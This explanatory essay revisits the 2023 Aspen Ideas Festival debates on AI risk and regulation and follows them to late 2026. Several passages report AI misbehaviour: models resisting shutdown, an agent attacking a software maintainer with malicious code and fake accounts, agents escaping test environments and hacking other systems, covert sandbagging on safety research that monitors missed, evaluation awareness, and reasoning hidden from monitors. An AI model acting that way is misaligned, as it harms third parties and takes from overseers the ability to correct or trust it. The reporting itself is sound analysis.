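The left-hand column rises steadily, while the right-hand one stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its sudden improvement became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing or close to it.

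This is a strong objection to the idea that something mysterious happens inside a model at a certain size, but it is less reassuring about risk. A bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten is useless, so the right-hand column is the one that matters for most practical purposes. Forecasters can also follow the smooth curve only if they already know which ability to measure.

Later work has made some jumps more predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would be able to do it without that training. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. The method is useful, but somebody still has to think of the task in advance.

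The best recent evidence for Raskin's broader point came from outside such tests. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that after they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The team had discovered the effect by accident, and other researchers they asked to predict the results did not expect it. As of 2026, the claim that abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale looks weaker than it did at Aspen, but developers still get behaviour they neither wanted nor foresaw.

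### What researchers have since found inside the models

Deb Roy said at Aspen that models build up knowledge in ways their developers can't explain, and his remark has held up well. The Computer History Museum's *What Is Real?* reports that Schmidt made a similar point at another event, comparing AI to a teenager who can't explain why they did something. At that event, Huttenlocher answered that people have to audit the machines.

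Interpretability researchers try to do this by working out what a model's internal numbers represent. There was already some evidence for Roy's view in 2023. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered this internal record of the board, the model's next moves changed to fit, so it was evidently using the record to choose them.

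Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic went further with a commercial model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They found that the model added two numbers by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. A model's account of its own reasoning can therefore be wrong even when its answer is right. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which was much more than anyone could explain in 2023 but still far too little for an audit.

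### Schmidt and Huttenlocher at the Monday plenary

Schmidt, who was 68, said at the Monday plenary that he expected AGI in his lifetime, according to NBC News Clone. He thought people would have fairly good control of AI for about ten years, and he worried that systems might develop a language of their own. Huttenlocher saw a lasting difference between humans and machines, and thought the danger came from people. The Aspen Ideas podcast page displays the line "You should be afraid of people, not A.I. The bad actors are us." The page doesn't name the speaker, but the line matches Huttenlocher's view.

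Huttenlocher and Schmidt were partly answering different questions. Sentience is whether a machine has experiences, autonomy is how much it does without a person directing it, and misuse is about what people do with it. Huttenlocher may be right that machines will always differ from us in some deep way, but we can infer little from this about Schmidt's ten-year timeline. A program doesn't need feelings to delete files that its owner wanted to keep, and a machine could be conscious and still obey perfectly.

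Misuse is harder to separate from autonomy, because a person can deliberately release an autonomous system. Schmidt later gave an example in a talk quoted in *Eric Schmidt on recursive self improvement*, saying that an evil person would simply tell a computer to learn everything. On Huttenlocher's view, the bad actor in that case is still the person, but stopping the person afterwards might not stop the system.

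Schmidt's worry about language has a modest precedent. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained two chatbots to bargain and found that if both kept learning, they drifted away from normal English. The researchers prevented this by holding one of them fixed. Schmidt was thinking of much more capable systems. In an interview with Gardels, in *Mapping AI’s Rapid Advance*, he imagined many people's AI agents working together in a language that humans can't follow, and called that "the limit, in my view."

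His remedy was to unplug them. By December 2024 he was less sure this would be simple, and said "we better have somebody with the hand on the plug, metaphorically", as Fortune (2024) reported. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested a small version of the problem in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Several models sometimes interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down, and OpenAI's o3 occasionally did so even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The test was artificial, and the models could not have stopped anyone from cutting the power. Unplugging would be much harder if copies of a model were running on thousands of computers with different owners.

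Schmidt has also shortened his timeline. In 2025 he predicted AGI within "three to five years", according to Al-Sibai's *Former Google CEO Warns That AI Is About to Escape Human Control*. That December he predicted AI that learns and improves on its own in four years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). He had treated this kind of learning as the point where the danger begins, so by his later forecast the danger could begin by the end of 2029, more than three years before the ten-year period he described at Aspen ends.

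He didn't expect companies to wait until then. He told the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that they had three to five years to "get their act together", TIME reported. Bengio replied, much as Harris and Raskin would have, that people in these companies don't want a catastrophe, but the companies are in a race to win.

### Who decides when a weapon fires?

The plenary also covered warfare, where human control has a fairly definite meaning. In *The Age of AI* (2021), written with the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had distinguished weapons in which AI helps a human operator from weapons that decide to kill by themselves. They approved of the American aim of keeping to weapons with a human operator, but warned that a system able to learn might come to exceed the limits people had set for it.

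The Harvard Gazette (2023), reporting on one of Schmidt's talks that autumn, says that US military law requires human control and oversight. This slightly overstates the rule, which is a Pentagon directive. The January 2023 version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise when launching a weapon, without approving each target it picks.

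Schmidt has since been heavily involved in developing AI-powered drones for Ukraine, through ventures that include White Stork and Swift Beat, according to Gardels in *AI & Drones*. At a conference in May 2025, he said he had originally thought it would be enough to build drones that find a target with AI and hit it, but he had been wrong, according to a Milken Institute transcript (2025). He said that operators want to see what they are doing, targets move, the aiming isn't perfect, and Ukrainian units compete for points that require proof of a kill.

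These are practical reasons for keeping a person involved, and engineers could remove most of them. Schmidt also said that Russia had the best electronic warfare in the world. A drone that loses its radio link must abandon the attack or finish it alone, so jamming gives both armies a motive to build drones that can finish alone. People may then give up control deliberately, because keeping it puts them at too great a disadvantage in battle.

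### The two open letters

Two groups of signatories had publicly raised the question of whether AI could end humanity before it was discussed at the festival. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to step in if they refused. They warned of near-term harms, such as propaganda and lost jobs, and of existential risk, including the loss of control of civilisation.

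The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. The statement is one sentence long and proposes no specific action. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

Harris and Raskin signed the March letter, as did Steve Wozniak, the Apple co-founder who had introduced their talk in San Francisco two weeks earlier. Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate, also signed it and came to Aspen, but he spoke there about a new political party, according to NBC's video page for the plenary, *Tech leaders discuss A.I. ethics and regulation at Aspen Ideas Festival*. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind and James Manyika of Google signed the May statement. Manyika may have discussed AI at the festival.

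Neither Schmidt nor Huttenlocher was among the prominent signatories of either text. Schmidt had publicly opposed a pause, mainly because he thought China would benefit, according to Prakash's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (2023).

The campaigners signed the call for a six-month pause, while the executives signed a warning of extinction that demanded nothing comparable of their companies. The executives may still have been sincere, since someone can believe both that AI might kill everyone and that a six-month pause would do nothing to prevent it. But Ibrahim, who sat on the ethics panel, had signed a starker warning than Raskin gave in March, when he and Harris left the extinction scenario aside.

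Sam Altman of OpenAI also signed only the May statement. In November 2026, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each further step, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Their reasoning is close to that of the March letter, whose signatories wanted developers to show that the risks were manageable before going further.

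### A third of the way through Schmidt's ten years

Schmidt's decade of fairly good control would last until mid-2033, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that "fairly good" was too optimistic for some of the strongest models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, ran a cybersecurity exercise with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to the institute, no harm resulted. But when its staff replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often.

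There have been other such cases. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December 2026. The agents did not need sentience or a private language to do this. They were pursuing tasks people had given them, but in ways those people had not authorised, so the cases fall under autonomy rather than misuse.

A less visible failure may matter more for Schmidt's estimate, because people can't know to unplug a system if they don't know that anything is wrong. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as research into AI's capabilities, and about 10% when it presented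 the work as safety research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this.

Developers have also shown that they can regain some control. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). It is hard to know how far to trust the lower number, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently when it doesn't. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK institute reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test.

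The same report describes a problem close to Schmidt's fear about language. Researchers often supervise a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but the institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing any. More of their reasoning now happens where nobody can yet reliably read it, although they haven't invented a language that people can't understand.

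## What rules did the speakers want, and what followed?

Almost no one who spoke about AI at Aspen defended the existing rules. Introducing the Monday plenary, Aspen Ideas noted that the United States had little federal regulation of technology and had written it before AI existed in its current form. Joanna Stern said on the deepfake panel that the country had to do something. NBC News Clone reported that Suzanne Nossel of Facebook's Oversight Board wondered how a society could decide when to slow a technology down, and thought it very hard to rein one in once it was widely used. The speakers differed over whom to regulate. Eric Schmidt talked about the platforms that spread content and Daniel Huttenlocher about the companies that use AI, while others were already thinking about the laboratories that build the models.

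### Free speech for people, but not for computers

Schmidt wanted to limit Section 230, the 1996 US law that largely shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. A speaker at Brookings (2023), a Washington think tank, had explained the law's two protections that February: the person who posts something is responsible for it, and a platform may take a post down without being liable for removing it, even if the First Amendment protects the post.

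Schmidt objected to social media companies promoting engaging posts, especially ones that cause outrage. He told the plenary that he was for free speech for humans but not for computers, according to NBC News Clone. He had explained in more detail to PBS (2022) that the platforms optimise for revenue, that the best way to get revenue is engagement, and that the best way to get engagement is outrage. He also said that 15 years earlier, when he was running Google and it had just bought YouTube, "we thought that the correct answer for bad speech was more speech", but that experience had shown otherwise.

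The distinction between a user's post and the platform's promotion of it is attractive because platforms wouldn't have to check every post. A user could still rant online, but the company would be responsible for the software that showed the rant to a million strangers. The distinction is harder to draw in law because people at the company decide what the software should favour. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to show as the company's own expression, but it did not decide whether the same applies to a feed that only follows users' behaviour.

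About eight weeks later, federal appeals judges in Philadelphia used this reasoning against a platform. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, the mother of a ten-year-old girl sued after TikTok recommended a video of a choking "challenge" and the girl died attempting it. The judges held that if the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, Section 230 did not cover it, because the law only protects platforms from liability for other people's speech. They got close to the result Schmidt wanted, but they did so by treating the computer's output as speech, the opposite of what he suggested.

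The main problem with narrowing Section 230 is that almost every useful website ranks and recommends content. Six days before the plenary, Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote the law, gave his *Keynote Remarks* (2023) at an event about how reform could harm libraries, digital archives and Wikipedia, which also depend on the law. A company that fears lawsuits over what it promotes may also hide anything contentious, including true accusations against powerful people.

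It isn't clear whether Section 230 protects chatbots. The law covers information from "another information content provider", and a chatbot composes its own sentences. Wyden thought the law did not apply to chatbots. A participant in a discussion at Tech Policy Press called the question "really complicated" and argued that Congress had expected the law to accommodate new technology. The Supreme Court could have clarified the law's scope in May 2023, in a case about YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos, but a speaker at Brookings (2023) said it "basically punted".

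Congress had not changed the text of Section 230 by the end of 2025, although senators from both parties had proposed excluding generative AI from it, and others had proposed repealing it. In April 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of the subject's complaint. The act is much narrower than Schmidt's proposal and does not address outrage.

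### Making the user of AI responsible

Huttenlocher, who thought people were the bad actors, wanted to hold the companies that apply AI responsible. The argument for this is that the harm depends on the application. The same model can be used to suggest a recipe or to reject a job applicant, and only the second use needs much legal attention.

He developed this idea later that year with his MIT colleagues Asu Ozdaglar and David Goldston in *A Framework for U.S. AI Governance* (2023). They proposed starting with activities the law already regulates. For example, if a person needs a licence to practise medicine, software that does a doctor's work should meet comparable standards.

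But a business that rents a model over the internet can't see inside it or retrain it. If the model has a fault, the same fault turns up in thousands of products, and only the developer can fix it at the source. Huttenlocher and his colleagues partly accepted this argument. They thought a component's supplier should share responsibility when the component doesn't perform as promised.

Huttenlocher worried about both too much regulation and too little. He said that China would not limit its own development, so Western rules might let it take the lead. However, China already had rules on deepfakes, and two weeks after the plenary it issued rules for generative AI that made providers responsible for what their services produce. These rules covered services for the public and exempted systems that a company was only developing, so his claim was more accurate about development than about AI in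 general.

### The panel on ethical AI

The panel with Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study and Christina Montgomery of IBM got much less press attention than the plenary. In its description of the panel, Aspen Ideas asks what guardrails could stop bad actors from causing "the worst imaginable outcomes", and who could put those guardrails in place and enforce them. The panellists discussed what companies, governments and civil society could realistically do, and Deirdre Bosa of CNBC took questions from the audience.

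In the one proposal on record from Aspen, Montgomery spoke of the need for transparency when people are interacting with AI, according to Story Partners' *Spotlight on AI Takes Center Stage at Aspen Ideas Festival*. The other positions below come from statements the three panellists or their employers made elsewhere.

Montgomery had told the Senate in May that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. She wanted the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, a clear definition of those uses, and assessments of how such systems affect people. She also said that people should be told when they are dealing with AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, testifying alongside her, proposed a new agency to license the most capable models, while Montgomery preferred to rely on existing regulators.

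Telling people that they are talking to a machine is easy, and it lets them ask for a human. But fraudsters won't do it, and it does less to protect people from persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans policy arguments that AI had written. Labeling the arguments as AI-written made little difference to how much they changed participants' minds, even though most believed the label.

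Nelson had led the White House's work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. It has five principles:

- Systems should be safe and effective, and developers should test them before use.
- Systems should not discriminate, and designers should check for unequal results.
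- People should have control over their data, and systems should collect only what they need.
- People should know when an automated system is in use and get an explanation of how it affected the outcome.
- People should be able to opt out where appropriate and reach a human who can fix a mistake.

The blueprint's obvious weakness is that it isn't law. People whom a system treats unfairly can't sue under it and have to find an existing statute that applies. Nelson's concerns also went beyond the blueprint's list. Informal notes from a panel on 6 June, *2023-06-06 at IAS* (2023), record a discussion with her about risks ranging from discrimination and worse working conditions to extinction.

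Ibrahim described DeepMind's own approach a few weeks before the festival in TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023). The company relied on scientific testing and peer review, an internal committee with ethicists and security experts, a set of operating principles, and outside advice. Before releasing AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures, it consulted more than 30 experts. DeepMind had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but the experts advised keeping them. Low confidence turned out to be a useful sign that a protein has no fixed structure.

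This example shows that outside advice can improve a product when the company wants the advice. It gives less reason to expect the same when safety would cost the company money or business. DeepMind's principles ruled out autonomous weapons in 2023, but in February 2025 Google dropped its own pledge not to build AI for weapons, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote the announcement. Ibrahim did not think self-regulation was enough. TechInformed reported that she called for regulation in London that September, saying "We need to take an international approach to this".

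### Regulating uses or regulating models

Suppose a company builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model, and the tool decides which applications a recruiter sees. Under rules that govern how AI is used, the vendor or the employer has to check the results. If 400 men and 300 women apply and the tool passes on 120 men and 63 women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, a ratio of 0.7. By a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of discrimination, so the employer would have to justify the difference or change the tool. Nelson's principles would also let applicants know that software was screening them and ask a person to review their application.

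New York City began enforcing a law of this kind on 5 July 2023, nine days after the plenary. Employers that use automated hiring tools have to publish a yearly bias audit and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. Some of the rest may not have used such tools, but the law gives employers a lot of discretion to decide that it doesn't apply to them, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it does.

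Rules for models start earlier, with the developer. Regulators need a way to pick out the most capable models, and so far they have mostly used the amount of computing that went into training. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ for its strictest model rules, but below the 10²⁶ that President Biden set for reporting to the US government. The main advantage of a computing threshold is that computing is easy to measure before a model exists. But as training methods improve, a model below the threshold can be as capable as an older one above it.

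If the hiring tool's model is above the line, its developer has to test it for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. The model could pass every such test and still give the employer a ratio of 0.7. An audit of the hiring tool would not reveal that the underlying model can break out of a test environment. The audit would also come too late, because the serious incident the UK AI Security Institute described in 2026 happened during testing. So a government worried about both discrimination and loss of control needs both kinds of rule, and it has to make developers give their customers enough information to comply.

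Montgomery and Huttenlocher clearly favored regulating how AI is used. Nelson's blueprint also focuses on uses, though its proposal for testing before release could apply to developers. Aza Raskin took the opposite approach, having signed the letter calling for laboratories to stop training stronger models.

Ibrahim was closer to Raskin than to Montgomery, at least judging by her colleagues' work. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane of DeepMind and colleagues, proposed testing general-purpose models for dangerous abilities and for a tendency to use them, then using the results to decide whether to continue training or release the model. Google itself told the US government that June that it preferred specialised regulators, advised by a central agency, to a "Department of AI".

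Schmidt's position is the hardest to classify. The limits he favored on Section 230 would regulate one use of AI, the ranking of posts. But he had told NBC in May that companies should set the boundaries for AI models first, because nobody in government could get them right. This was a fair point about expertise in 2023, but it leaves companies to decide how safe to make their models while they compete with each other.

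### What governments did

The White House began roughly as Schmidt would have liked. On 21 July 2023, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and four other companies voluntarily promised it that they would let outsiders test their models before release, protect the models from theft and help people recognise AI-made content. IBM joined in September.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded 16 signatories on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about 50%, and most companies scored zero for protecting their models from theft. A company may have good security that it doesn't disclose, so the grades probably understate what some of them do, but the public can't check.

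Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 combined both approaches. Developers had to tell the government about safety tests on models above the computing threshold, and federal agencies had to deal with AI in areas such as housing and employment. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this alone because Congress had not put the rules into law. That April he told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results, such as the 0.7 ratio above. Relying on existing regulators, as Montgomery and Huttenlocher proposed, works only while those regulators want to enforce the law.

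States had considered more than 80 AI bills in 2023 by the time of the festival, according to Story Partners. The most important argument was in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a safety bill for the largest models in September 2024. Newsom objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings, an argument close to the one Montgomery had made to the Senate. After the veto, Terra Terwilliger, a director at Google DeepMind, called for consensus on what counts as safe and responsible AI (Brice, 2024, *Google DeepMind director calls for clarity and consistency in AI regulations*). A year later Newsom signed a milder law that still singles out the largest models and requires their developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task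 force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Chris Berend of NBCUniversal predicted at Aspen that Europe might pass the first major AI rules and influence the American ones. He was right about Europe, where the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. The European Commission originally designed the act to regulate AI by use, with hiring classed as high-risk, and legislators added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The duties for models began to apply in August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

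Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Its first big case concerns the Anthropic and OpenAI agents that escaped from test environments. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg story that Reuters summarised on 4 December. Some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such testing (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). If they are right, the act has the same gap as a law about uses, even though it includes special rules for models.

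The American position in late 2026 is harder to describe because Trump keeps changing his emphasis. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails if they kept the country from falling far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

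### How far ahead of China?

Schmidt said at the plenary that the United States was still a couple of years ahead of China in AI. In December 2024 he told ABC News that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months.

Epoch AI, a research group, measured the American lead in *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (2026) by finding how much earlier an American model had reached the best Chinese model's score. The gap varied between 4 and 14 months, so Schmidt's estimate of two years was probably too high even in 2023, unless he was thinking of something other than released models.

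The gap is smaller now. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The leading American laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead is longer. AI is also improving faster than it was in 2023, so three months may now bring more progress than it did then. The American advantage in computing power is still enormous. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

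The size of the American lead matters for Huttenlocher's worry about overregulation. Schmidt opposed a six-month pause because of China, but by his own estimate it would have used up only about a quarter of that lead. Today the same pause would be twice as long as the gap Raschka measured, so Schmidt's objection is stronger now. However, the gap narrowed mostly while the US government put few limits on American models, so avoiding regulation evidently doesn't preserve a lead by itself.

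China may not stay unrestrained either. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Those standards could cover the development stage, which the 2023 rules did not regulate.
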